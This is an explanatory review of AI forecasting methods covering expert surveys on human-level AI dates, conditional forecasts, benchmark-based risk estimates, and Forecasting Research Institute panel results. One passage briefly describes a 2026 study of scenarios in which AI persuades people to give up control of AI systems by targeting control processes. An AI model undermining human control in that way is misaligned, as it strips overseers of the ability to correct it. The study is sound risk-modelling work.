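An event can be informative to two forecasters without narrowing their disagreement. FRI therefore also calculates the "value of discrimination", which compares the current gap between their forecasts with the gap they expect to remain once they know whether the event happened. A negative value means they expect the gap to widen.

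The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, used conditional forecasts with 22 people who disagreed about the risks of AI. The participants, some concerned and some sceptical, looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow this gap by only about one percentage point.

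This suggests that forecasting AI milestones more accurately over the next few years would not settle the argument, because the two groups would still interpret the milestones differently.

### Estimates conditional on benchmark scores

More recent work asks experts what AI models with different scores on a standard test, or benchmark, could help people do. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop in which experts linked scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to probabilities in a model of cyberattacks. It presents the results as a preliminary demonstration and suggests repeating the exercise with more participants, longer discussion or further rounds.

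*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a fuller procedure. Analysts divide a possible harm into parameters, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, and choose a benchmark for each. Experts estimate each parameter at five levels of performance on its benchmark, giving a best guess and a confidence interval. They first answer alone. Then, unlike Delphi panellists, they discuss their estimates directly as a group before answering again.

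This method covers one row of a cross-impact matrix. AI capability affects every parameter, but the parameters do not affect capability, and experts do not judge how the parameters affect one another. Capability has five possible states, so a model with 30 parameters still needs 150 estimates from each expert in each round.

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) extends this kind of risk modelling to cases where AI might persuade people to give up control of AI systems. It pairs the settings that AI might target with the control processes it might attack, and gives a representative scenario for each pair. Each scenario is a sequence of events ending in a decision that undermines control, so it follows a single path and does not show how all the events affect one another.

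These conditional estimates don't produce a date unless someone also forecasts the benchmark. Suppose a step in an attack has a 20% chance of success with current models and a 50% chance with models that reach the next benchmark level. If models have a 60% chance of reaching that level by the end of next year, the forecast for the step is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 50%, or 38%.

Conditioning on benchmarks has a practical advantage over conditioning on rare disasters because new scores appear often, so forecasters soon learn which estimate applies. Checking whether that estimate was right is much harder, since attackers and victims may both keep an attack secret. The estimates also become less useful once models exceed the highest level the experts considered.

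### Has any of this improved an AI forecast?

No published case seems to show that any of these methods made the forecast of an AI milestone more accurate. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), which used a Delphi study to decide what AI forecasters should research, listed the effectiveness of existing methods as an open question. A high value of information does not show that a method is effective, because it depends entirely on the forecaster's beliefs, so someone with a mistaken theory of AI may expect to learn a great deal from an irrelevant event.

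FRI proposes to survey its participants again once the questions for 2030 have resolved. That would show whether people change their estimates as they said they would, but not whether their new estimates are any better, since the answer to the ultimate question may not be known until 2100.

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, found a way to measure the value of information from real events. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and had eight language models propose an intermediate question for each. They then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the intermediate question resolved with its average in the 24 hours after. If the probability moved from *p* to *p*′, the score is

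*p*′ log₂(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*))

In the household robot example, a rise from 40% to 70% scores 0.265, and a fall from 40% to 10% scores 0.326. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected score is 0.296, which equals the value of information calculated earlier. Researchers can therefore estimate this value by averaging scores over many questions, without knowing how the price would have moved if the answer had been different.

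Even the best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing, so much of the movement may have had little to do with their questions. However, Dai and colleagues found that questions from the higher-scoring models helped external forecasters make better predictions on average. This is the closest thing to evidence that such questions improve forecasts, but it comes from general prediction-market questions rather than AI milestones.

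A direct test of whether conditional questions improve forecasts would need many AI milestones that are due within a year or two and have clear resolution criteria. Organisers would divide forecasters into two groups at random. One group would estimate each milestone's probability directly. The other would estimate the probability of an earlier event, and the milestone's probability with and without that event. The organisers would use these estimates to calculate an overall probability for the milestone. Both groups should spend the same amount of time, since any advantage might otherwise come from thinking for longer. The organisers would then compare how accurate the two groups' probabilities were.

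The same test could check the conditional estimates. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that only part of a conditional forecast can be checked against events, because the rest is counterfactual. But if forecasters give estimates both with and without the earlier event, one of the two will always apply.

If that estimate typically differed from the original overall estimate by 20 percentage points, about 100 independent milestones would be enough to show which was more accurate, compared with nearly 10,000 for the two-point adjustment in the robot matrix. AI milestones are rarely independent, so a real test would need more than 100, preferably spread over several years.

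## How the definition of human-level AI changes the forecast date

Since 2009, researchers have repeatedly asked AI experts when machines will match or surpass people in general, and the resulting dates range from 2030 to 2164. Much of that range comes from differences between the questions, but some comes from differences between the respondents.

### What each survey asked

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed people at a 2009 conference on AGI. Its milestones included solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, passing the Turing test (being mistaken for a person in conversation), and producing science worthy of a Nobel Prize.

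In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided established terms such as AGI because these might have linked their questionnaire with particular groups or opinions.

The research group AI Impacts kept the name but raised the standard. In its 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), machines had to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts repeated the survey almost unchanged in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which a much larger group answered the question. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey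 in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked when AI systems could do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are currently paid to do. They did not mention general intelligence. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute used a question that leaves out physical work but sets a higher standard for the rest.

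| Survey | Replies (response rate) | What machines must do | Even chance by | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 (unknown) | Third-grade problems; Turing test; Nobel-quality science | 2030; 2040; 2045 | One round |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | One round |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | One round |
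| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 complete (40%) | 50%; 90%; 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2028; 2043; 2068 | One round |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | Same as 2016 | 2060 | One round |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Same as 2016 | 2047 | One round |
| AI Impacts, 2024, as reported by Portfolio | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | Same as 2016 | 2042 | One round |
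| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Standing expert panel | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if before 2100 | Repeated surveys |

None of the one-round surveys is a Delphi study.

The organisers also calculated their dates differently. Müller and Bostrom took the median of the respondents' 50% years and left out the seven people who answered "never". AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. For the 2016 survey, this gave 2061, while the median of the individual 50% years was 2057.

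The Forecasting Research Institute's date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who agrees with that 80%, and thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives this century, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 overall, so the year by which they give it a 50% chance overall must be later.

Some of the definitions are also vague. Müller and Bostrom admitted that they should have explained "most human professions", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions in which most people work. A machine might match people in 900 out of 1,000 professions while most workers had jobs in the other 100.

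### The respondents matter too

The stricter definition in AI Impacts' 2016 survey might explain why its date is 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's. Grace and colleagues expected less demanding definitions to produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's wording to a larger sample of experts. The median was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, slightly later than the median from AI Impacts' much stricter question. Walsh also surveyed readers of an article about a poker-playing program, whose median was 2039. He pointed out that the largest group in Müller and Bostrom's survey came from a conference on AGI, and that people who work on general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early. That group's median was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited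 AI researchers in the same survey.

Forecasts also differed widely by where respondents had studied. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74.

Comparing different surveys cannot show how much the definition matters. Better evidence comes from putting different questions to the same people, or to random halves of the same group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same respondents about different thresholds, and the median forecast was 25 years for AI to manage 90% of paid tasks and 50 years for 99%. Writing "almost all" instead of "all" in a survey question may therefore move the forecast date by decades.

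An older example comes from the 2006 conference AI@50, whose organisers gave Müller and Bostrom the results. Of those who voted, 19% thought machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 50 years, and 41% said "never". Yet about half of those who voted on another question thought that within 50 years people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Understanding how to do something is easier than doing it, but the words "every aspect" probably also made people less likely to agree.

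### Every task or all occupations?

To forecast general ability, AI Impacts has asked some respondents when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation, which it calls "full automation of labor".

| Survey | Every task | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
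| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

These dates are in the wrong order. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The chance of automating all occupations by 2047 should be at least as high as the chance of automating all tasks by that year. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual may have contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

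Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities in their report on the 2023 survey:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- People who were asked about all occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to go.
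- People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions said to consider only whether the machines were feasible.

The assumption about disruption seems too weak to explain most of the gap, unless respondents expected something to hold up research for decades. It is more plausible that they confused capability with adoption. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a forecaster's blog post, separates these. It gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and then an even chance that AI would actually be doing half of such work less than ten years later. A delay like that could explain part of the gap, but hardly 69 years of it.

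In 2016, respondents' median wait for a machine that could replace an AI researcher was between 80 and 124 years, depending on where they had studied. Respondents asked about "every task", which must include the tasks of AI research, gave machines an even chance of doing them all within 45 years. The inconsistency therefore appears even when the question names one occupation and respondents don't have to imagine the last job to be automated.

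Perhaps respondents are especially aware of the difficulties of their own work. In 2023, they most often named computing and mathematical jobs as likely to be among the last automated. A researcher may picture a series of well-defined problems when reading "every task", but think of everything that makes the job difficult when reading "AI researcher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists some of these difficulties, such as ambiguous goals and the long time it takes to learn whether a new algorithm helped. If a job also requires deciding which tasks are worth doing, respondents may not count that decision as a task.

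AI Impacts could test these explanations by asking some respondents the question about occupations with the assumption about science but without the list of jobs. Until it does, nobody can tell which date is closer to what AI researchers believe, or whether they have a settled belief.

### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also varies how people express their forecasts. Half of the respondents receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give a number of years for each. The other half receive three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence) and give a probability for each.

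People can forecast the same probability curve by supplying either years or probabilities, so the two methods should give about the same date. In 2023, people who supplied years gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 17 years (by 2040), while those who supplied probabilities gave an even chance within 34 years (by 2057). The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight. The effect was already present in 2016, when people who supplied years gave waits about 29% shorter in a regression that also allowed for region, seniority and citations.

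The numbers in the question probably influence the answers. Suppose an expert has only a vague sense that human-level AI is "a few decades" away. If asked when the chance of its arrival reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, the expert has to accept that it will almost certainly arrive at some point, and might answer 10, 20 and 50 years. If asked for the probability that it arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years, the same expert can stay cautious and answer 10%, 30% and 60%. A straight line between the last two answers puts the 50% year 33 years away instead of 20.

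Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate. Averaging the two forecasts is a reasonable compromise, but neither group gave the average date.

Respondents to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey were inconsistent in a different way. Their median estimate was that AI could do 60% of paid tasks in ten years, but they gave only an even chance that it could do 50% of them by then. Someone whose best guess is 60% should normally think AI is more likely than not to reach 50%.

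Changes in wording also make it hard to follow opinion over time. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (a different paper from the 2020 research agenda of that name), gave one group of respondents a new definition, which required machines to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That standard is clearer than "every task", but any difference from the 2016 result could be due to the new wording rather than a change in opinion. The shift in the forecast date from 2060 to 2047 between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys is better evidence that opinions changed, because the wording stayed the same. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the original two held very similar views to everyone else.

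### Replacing general intelligence with narrow tasks

One response to these problems is to ask about tasks that somebody can check instead of general intelligence. AI Impacts has asked both kinds of question since 2016, and the answers on narrow tasks have been steadier. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the date for "every task" moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations 48 years earlier. Most of the narrow tasks were expected within about ten years, which left less room for change, but a one-year shift is still proportionally small.

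The table compares some of the 2016 forecasts with what has happened since. The outcomes are judgments, and the tasks are a selection.

| Task | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best humans | 2019 | Late |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 in ability, though no AI has won it |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Late, as robots mostly fold more slowly |
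| Transcribe varied accents in noise as well as a typical human | 2024 | Early 2020s |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | About 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 | Apparently not met |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
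| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Possibly 2026, if the proofs survive review |

Of the seven tasks whose forecast dates have passed, machines managed four on time, about what one would expect from well-calibrated forecasters. Respondents were much less accurate about the order of the tasks. They expected a robot to fold laundry four years before a computer could write a good essay. They also put competition mathematics about 25 years too late, whereas RAND's panel had put translation too early.

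Checkable tasks have often been poor substitutes for general intelligence, because machines achieved them without the wider ability people expected. In 2016, researchers expected machines to prove publishable theorems at about the same time as they became able to do every task. A forecaster who had used mathematics as a stand-in for general ability would now conclude that general machine intelligence was almost here, even though robots still struggle with laundry.

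The Turing test has a similar problem. Müller and Bostrom thought a machine that met their definition would very likely pass the test, but a machine can pass without meeting the definition. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with both a human and an AI model, and the judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. By that version of the test, the milestone arrived about 15 years before the 2009 group's median date, even though GPT-4.5 could not do most human professions. RAND's IQ-test item had the same weakness.

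*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the 2009 survey, reports that one expert anticipated that better language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grade child. Other respondents thought the Turing test would be harder than Nobel-quality science, because the machine would have to fake human irrationality and hide its superior abilities, but imitating human conversation turned out to be easier.

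Narrow questions don't guarantee agreement either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would, by 2040, solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The definition could hardly have caused so much disagreement, so the experts must have had different expectations about AI.

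Some of AI Impacts' tasks are also harder to check than they look. The 2023 survey counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. The lack of an AI Angry Birds champion is therefore weak evidence that the forecast was wrong, because leading laboratories may not have wanted to build one.

### Keeping the broad question

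Planners need the broad question of when human-level AI will arrive, because they cannot use a list of narrow tasks to predict when a country will face mass unemployment or when AI might take over a company's research. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, wanted to keep the concept of human-level AI and define it better. His example is a machine that can do 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics at least as well as the median worker, after no more than six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the cost.

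Forecasters can change the figures in the definition to suit the decision. For effects on the job market, Muehlhauser suggests 70% of occupations, 12 months of training and the same cost as a human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might instead pick a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and ask when a machine could match a 90th-percentile worker at any cost. Forecasters who agree about AI could therefore give very different dates under these two definitions.

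Muehlhauser also points out that by the time a machine matches humans in the last occupation on the list, it will probably be far better than them in many of the others. This is a strong objection to using "every task" or "all occupations" definitions for planning, because a ministry that waited for machines to master the hardest job would miss most of the effects on the labour market.

A loose definition is no better. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll in which the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. By that definition, 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. A few months earlier, the Forecasting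 Research Institute's experts had forecast 2050. The Cybernews poll was small and its respondents may have been unusual, but much of the difference probably comes from defining AGI by "a wide range" of tasks rather than "every" task.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' approach of asking the same people about 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks seems the best compromise, because it shows how the date changes with the standard and lets planners choose the level that matters to them. The percentage still needs careful definition. The respondents expected AI to be able to do 40% of paid tasks by 2023 and 60% by 2028. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over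 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

The two figures measure different things, so this result doesn't show that AI is well ahead of the forecast. If text-based tasks made up 40% of all paid tasks, for example, and AI could do 70% of them, those would be only 28% of all paid tasks. Mertens and colleagues also counted work of "minimally sufficient" quality, whereas the forecast required a typical human's standard. And a model that succeeds at a task seven times out of ten can do the task, but not reliably enough for an employer.

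Muehlhauser also called for a Delphi-style exercise that would put roughly Müller and Bostrom's questions to people who had long studied AI timelines and to AI scientists who had given very different answers. Panel members would have to give reasons for their dates, though the dates themselves might not be more accurate. The organisers could then find out whether someone answered 2100 because of manual jobs such as plumbing, slow adoption by employers or an unsolved problem in AI.

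## What structured AI forecasting panels since 2022 have predicted

Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run a large tournament and a large standing panel, which have some of the features that Muehlhauser wanted. In both, AI experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics and programming. Neither is a Delphi study, and Delphi studies of AI in this period have mostly covered priorities and policy instead of dates.

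### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Over four months in 2022, FRI asked 169 forecasters 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Roughly half the forecasters were superforecasters and half experts. FRI wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether good short-range forecasters held distinctive views about the long run.

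*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a process of four stages, with incentives both for accurate predictions and for explanations that improved other people's accuracy:

1. Each forecaster answered alone.
2. Experts discussed the questions in teams with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters.
3. Experts and superforecasters worked together in mixed teams.
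4. Teams read the reasons that other teams had given, and members could revise their forecasts again.

The tournament kept several features of Delphi. Forecasters made their first estimates privately, saw other people's reasons and could revise their estimates several times, and the organisers reported medians without requiring agreement. But the organisers dropped controlled feedback and let team members argue with each other directly, so a persistent or confident member could have more influence than the rest, which Dalkey had wanted to prevent.

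Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views. Karger (2023) had already described the convergence between the two groups as minimal in *Forecasting existential risks*.

The groups also disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while AI experts gave 9%. For 2050, the figures were 20.5% and 46%, although only five AI experts answered.

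RAND's panels, by contrast, had converged considerably, perhaps because panellists saw a median to move towards. The tournament's forecasters had to deal with arguments, and Rowe and Wright had found that people who saw only reasons changed their forecasts least. Incentives may have mattered too. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 within a few months and reward its accuracy, so a forecaster loses little by keeping an extreme one.

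The lack of agreement is not necessarily a failure, because feedback often narrows a panel's range much more than it reduces its forecasts' error. If two informed groups still disagree after four months of argument, a planner has good reason to treat the question as unsettled.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores forecasts on 38 questions whose answers are now known. Some concern three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

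| AI result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results badly surprised both the superforecasters and the experts. The chance of all four cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'. The results were not independent, since better language models helped with all of them. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' figures about one in 500.

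The experts look better on AI, but they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, so they were more accurate only where change was fast. Their expectations fit Tichy's view that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own subjects.

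Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a benefit that a one-round survey also provides. But the median did not outperform an algorithm that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited simple algorithms because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The result is therefore weak evidence that trend extrapolation would beat the median on AI questions alone.

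FRI had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The scores therefore don't show which group is right about that risk. FRI's summary also doesn't compare forecasts from before and after the four months of discussions, so it doesn't show whether they made anyone more accurate.

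### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a new survey roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, or "waves". They were 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

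The organisers sought out prominent people, but only 280 of the about 4,000 on their lists took part, or 7%. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long been concerned about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences hardly changed the results, but it could not correct for differences nobody measured, such as how interesting people found the subject.

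Each wave has five or six questions, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on them. FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year and gives prizes for accuracy and for well-explained forecasts. Most questions have detailed resolution criteria, which AI Impacts' question about "every task" lacks.

FRI mostly asks new questions in each LEAP wave, so the waves are not Delphi rounds. Panellists can read the published results, but they do not immediately answer the same question again. FRI first repeated a question in Wave 8, in April and May 2026, nine months after first asking it. Panellists rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

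Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the groups by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Nine months of AI progress seems to have brought LEAP's two groups closer together, whereas the tournament's two sides had barely moved after four months of argument. The comparison is loose because the tournament asked a different question and LEAP's panellists could also have read each other's published reasons.

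### Disagreement is only half of the uncertainty

To measure panellists' own doubts as well as their disagreement, LEAP often asks for three figures: a best guess, a low figure with a 25% chance of proving too high, and a high figure with a 25% chance of proving too low. This lets Murphy and colleagues separate two kinds of variation:

Total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

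Across the questions that allow this calculation, disagreement between panellists and panellists' uncertainty about their own answers each account for about half of the total variance. Asking only for best guesses would have missed that uncertainty. The full standard deviation is about 1.4 times what disagreement alone would suggest.

The median expert expected people to use generative AI in 18% of US work hours in 2030. The middle half of the experts' best guesses ran from 9% to 30%. When Murphy and colleagues combined everyone's full forecasts, the middle half of the combined forecast ran from about 7% to 35%.

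The answers to LEAP's broadest questions depend on the panel's own future opinion. Wave 1 included scenarios for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The rapid scenario included novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, robots that do housework and AI researchers that compress years of work into weeks. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which FRI at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

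Predicting that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. Someone who is certain of that share is also certain that most panellists will not choose "rapid". FRI corrected the wording after critics pointed this out. The original question has the advantage that FRI can resolve it by asking the panel in 2030. But the answer will show what panellists think has happened, and they may disagree if AI has transformed mathematics while robots still struggle in ordinary homes.

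The AGI question in Wave 8 works similarly and resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if this happens before 2100, the median expert gives it a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it does not happen before 2100 moves the 50% year to the late 2050s, by linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because the medians may come from different people.

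### How LEAP's forecasts are doing

Most of LEAP's forecasts have not yet been resolved, but recent results are relevant to several of them. The table shows where those forecasts stood in early October 2026.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
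| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | Almost certainly passed |
| AI substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% chance | Open, with a claim to check |
| US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% chance | Open |

The forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, failed almost at once. The Forecasting Research Institute ran Wave 4 in November and December 2025. Its post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached 33%, the score the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. A commenter on the post noted that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous best models had each solved one, though not all the same one. The forecast was clearly too low, but a difference of two or three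 problems is a poor measure of how far AI had advanced.

The **task-length** forecast uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. When Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the record for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

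Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the recent doubling time for this measure at 4.2 months. At that rate, 1.5 hours would have become about six by the end of the year. The panel apparently either expected progress to slow or gave too much weight to the slower trend of earlier years.

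**FrontierMath** is a set of very hard mathematics problems. When FRI asked about it in 2025, the best model scored 19%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part, which LEAP's question did not include. A model with that score has almost certainly passed 75% on the easier problems, about four years ahead of the median forecast. However, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so forecasters in 2025 were predicting scores on a partly faulty test.

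The median expert gave a 10% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved by 2027. This forecast may also prove too cautious. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the prize problems, and the forecast event will have happened early if mathematicians accept the claim as a solution.

The question about **restricting a release** shows how much a resolution criterion can matter. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count, because the models were already public and the question concerned their initial release.

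### Fast trends, and why early scores can mislead

One possible reason for the low forecasts is that benchmark scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical problem triple every year, starting from a success rate of 5%. Its yearly scores will be about 5%, 14%, 32%, 59% and 81%. Someone who has seen only the first two scores and adds nine points a year will forecast 41% for the last one. The error is largest in the years when the test best distinguishes good models from bad ones.

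Extending the fastest recent trend is not always the right approach. The tournament's climate forecasts were too optimistic, and RAND's automation panel expected translation and household robots decades too early.

The LEAP results are also biased. Scoring a panel before its deadlines will reveal mostly underestimates, because a forecast can be proved too high only once its deadline arrives. If the median expert forecasts a score of 50% for December, a score of 60% in March proves the forecast too low, but a score of 20% in March could still rise to 50% by December.

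Questions that have all reached their deadline provide a fairer test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a different survey, whose median forecasts for 2025 were about right on several benchmarks, about 20 points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, and too high on another test. The tournament's AI questions had also reached their deadline, and its forecasts were much too low. Forecasters therefore seem to underestimate AI progress often, but not always.

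This conclusion rests on few independent results. Scores on mathematics, programming and exam benchmarks all rise when companies train better language models, so a forecaster who underestimated those models would be wrong on nearly every question. Ten such errors may be only slightly stronger evidence than two or three.

Benchmarks also tend to overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, because their problems are usually complete and come with a way to check the answer, while an employer may give someone a vague request and incomplete information. LEAP tries to cover practical effects too. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and AI to use 7% of US electricity. These forecasts can't be scored yet, and some will be awkward to score. For example, panellists forecasting AI's share of work hours saw a starting figure of 2%, which researchers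 later revised to about 4%.

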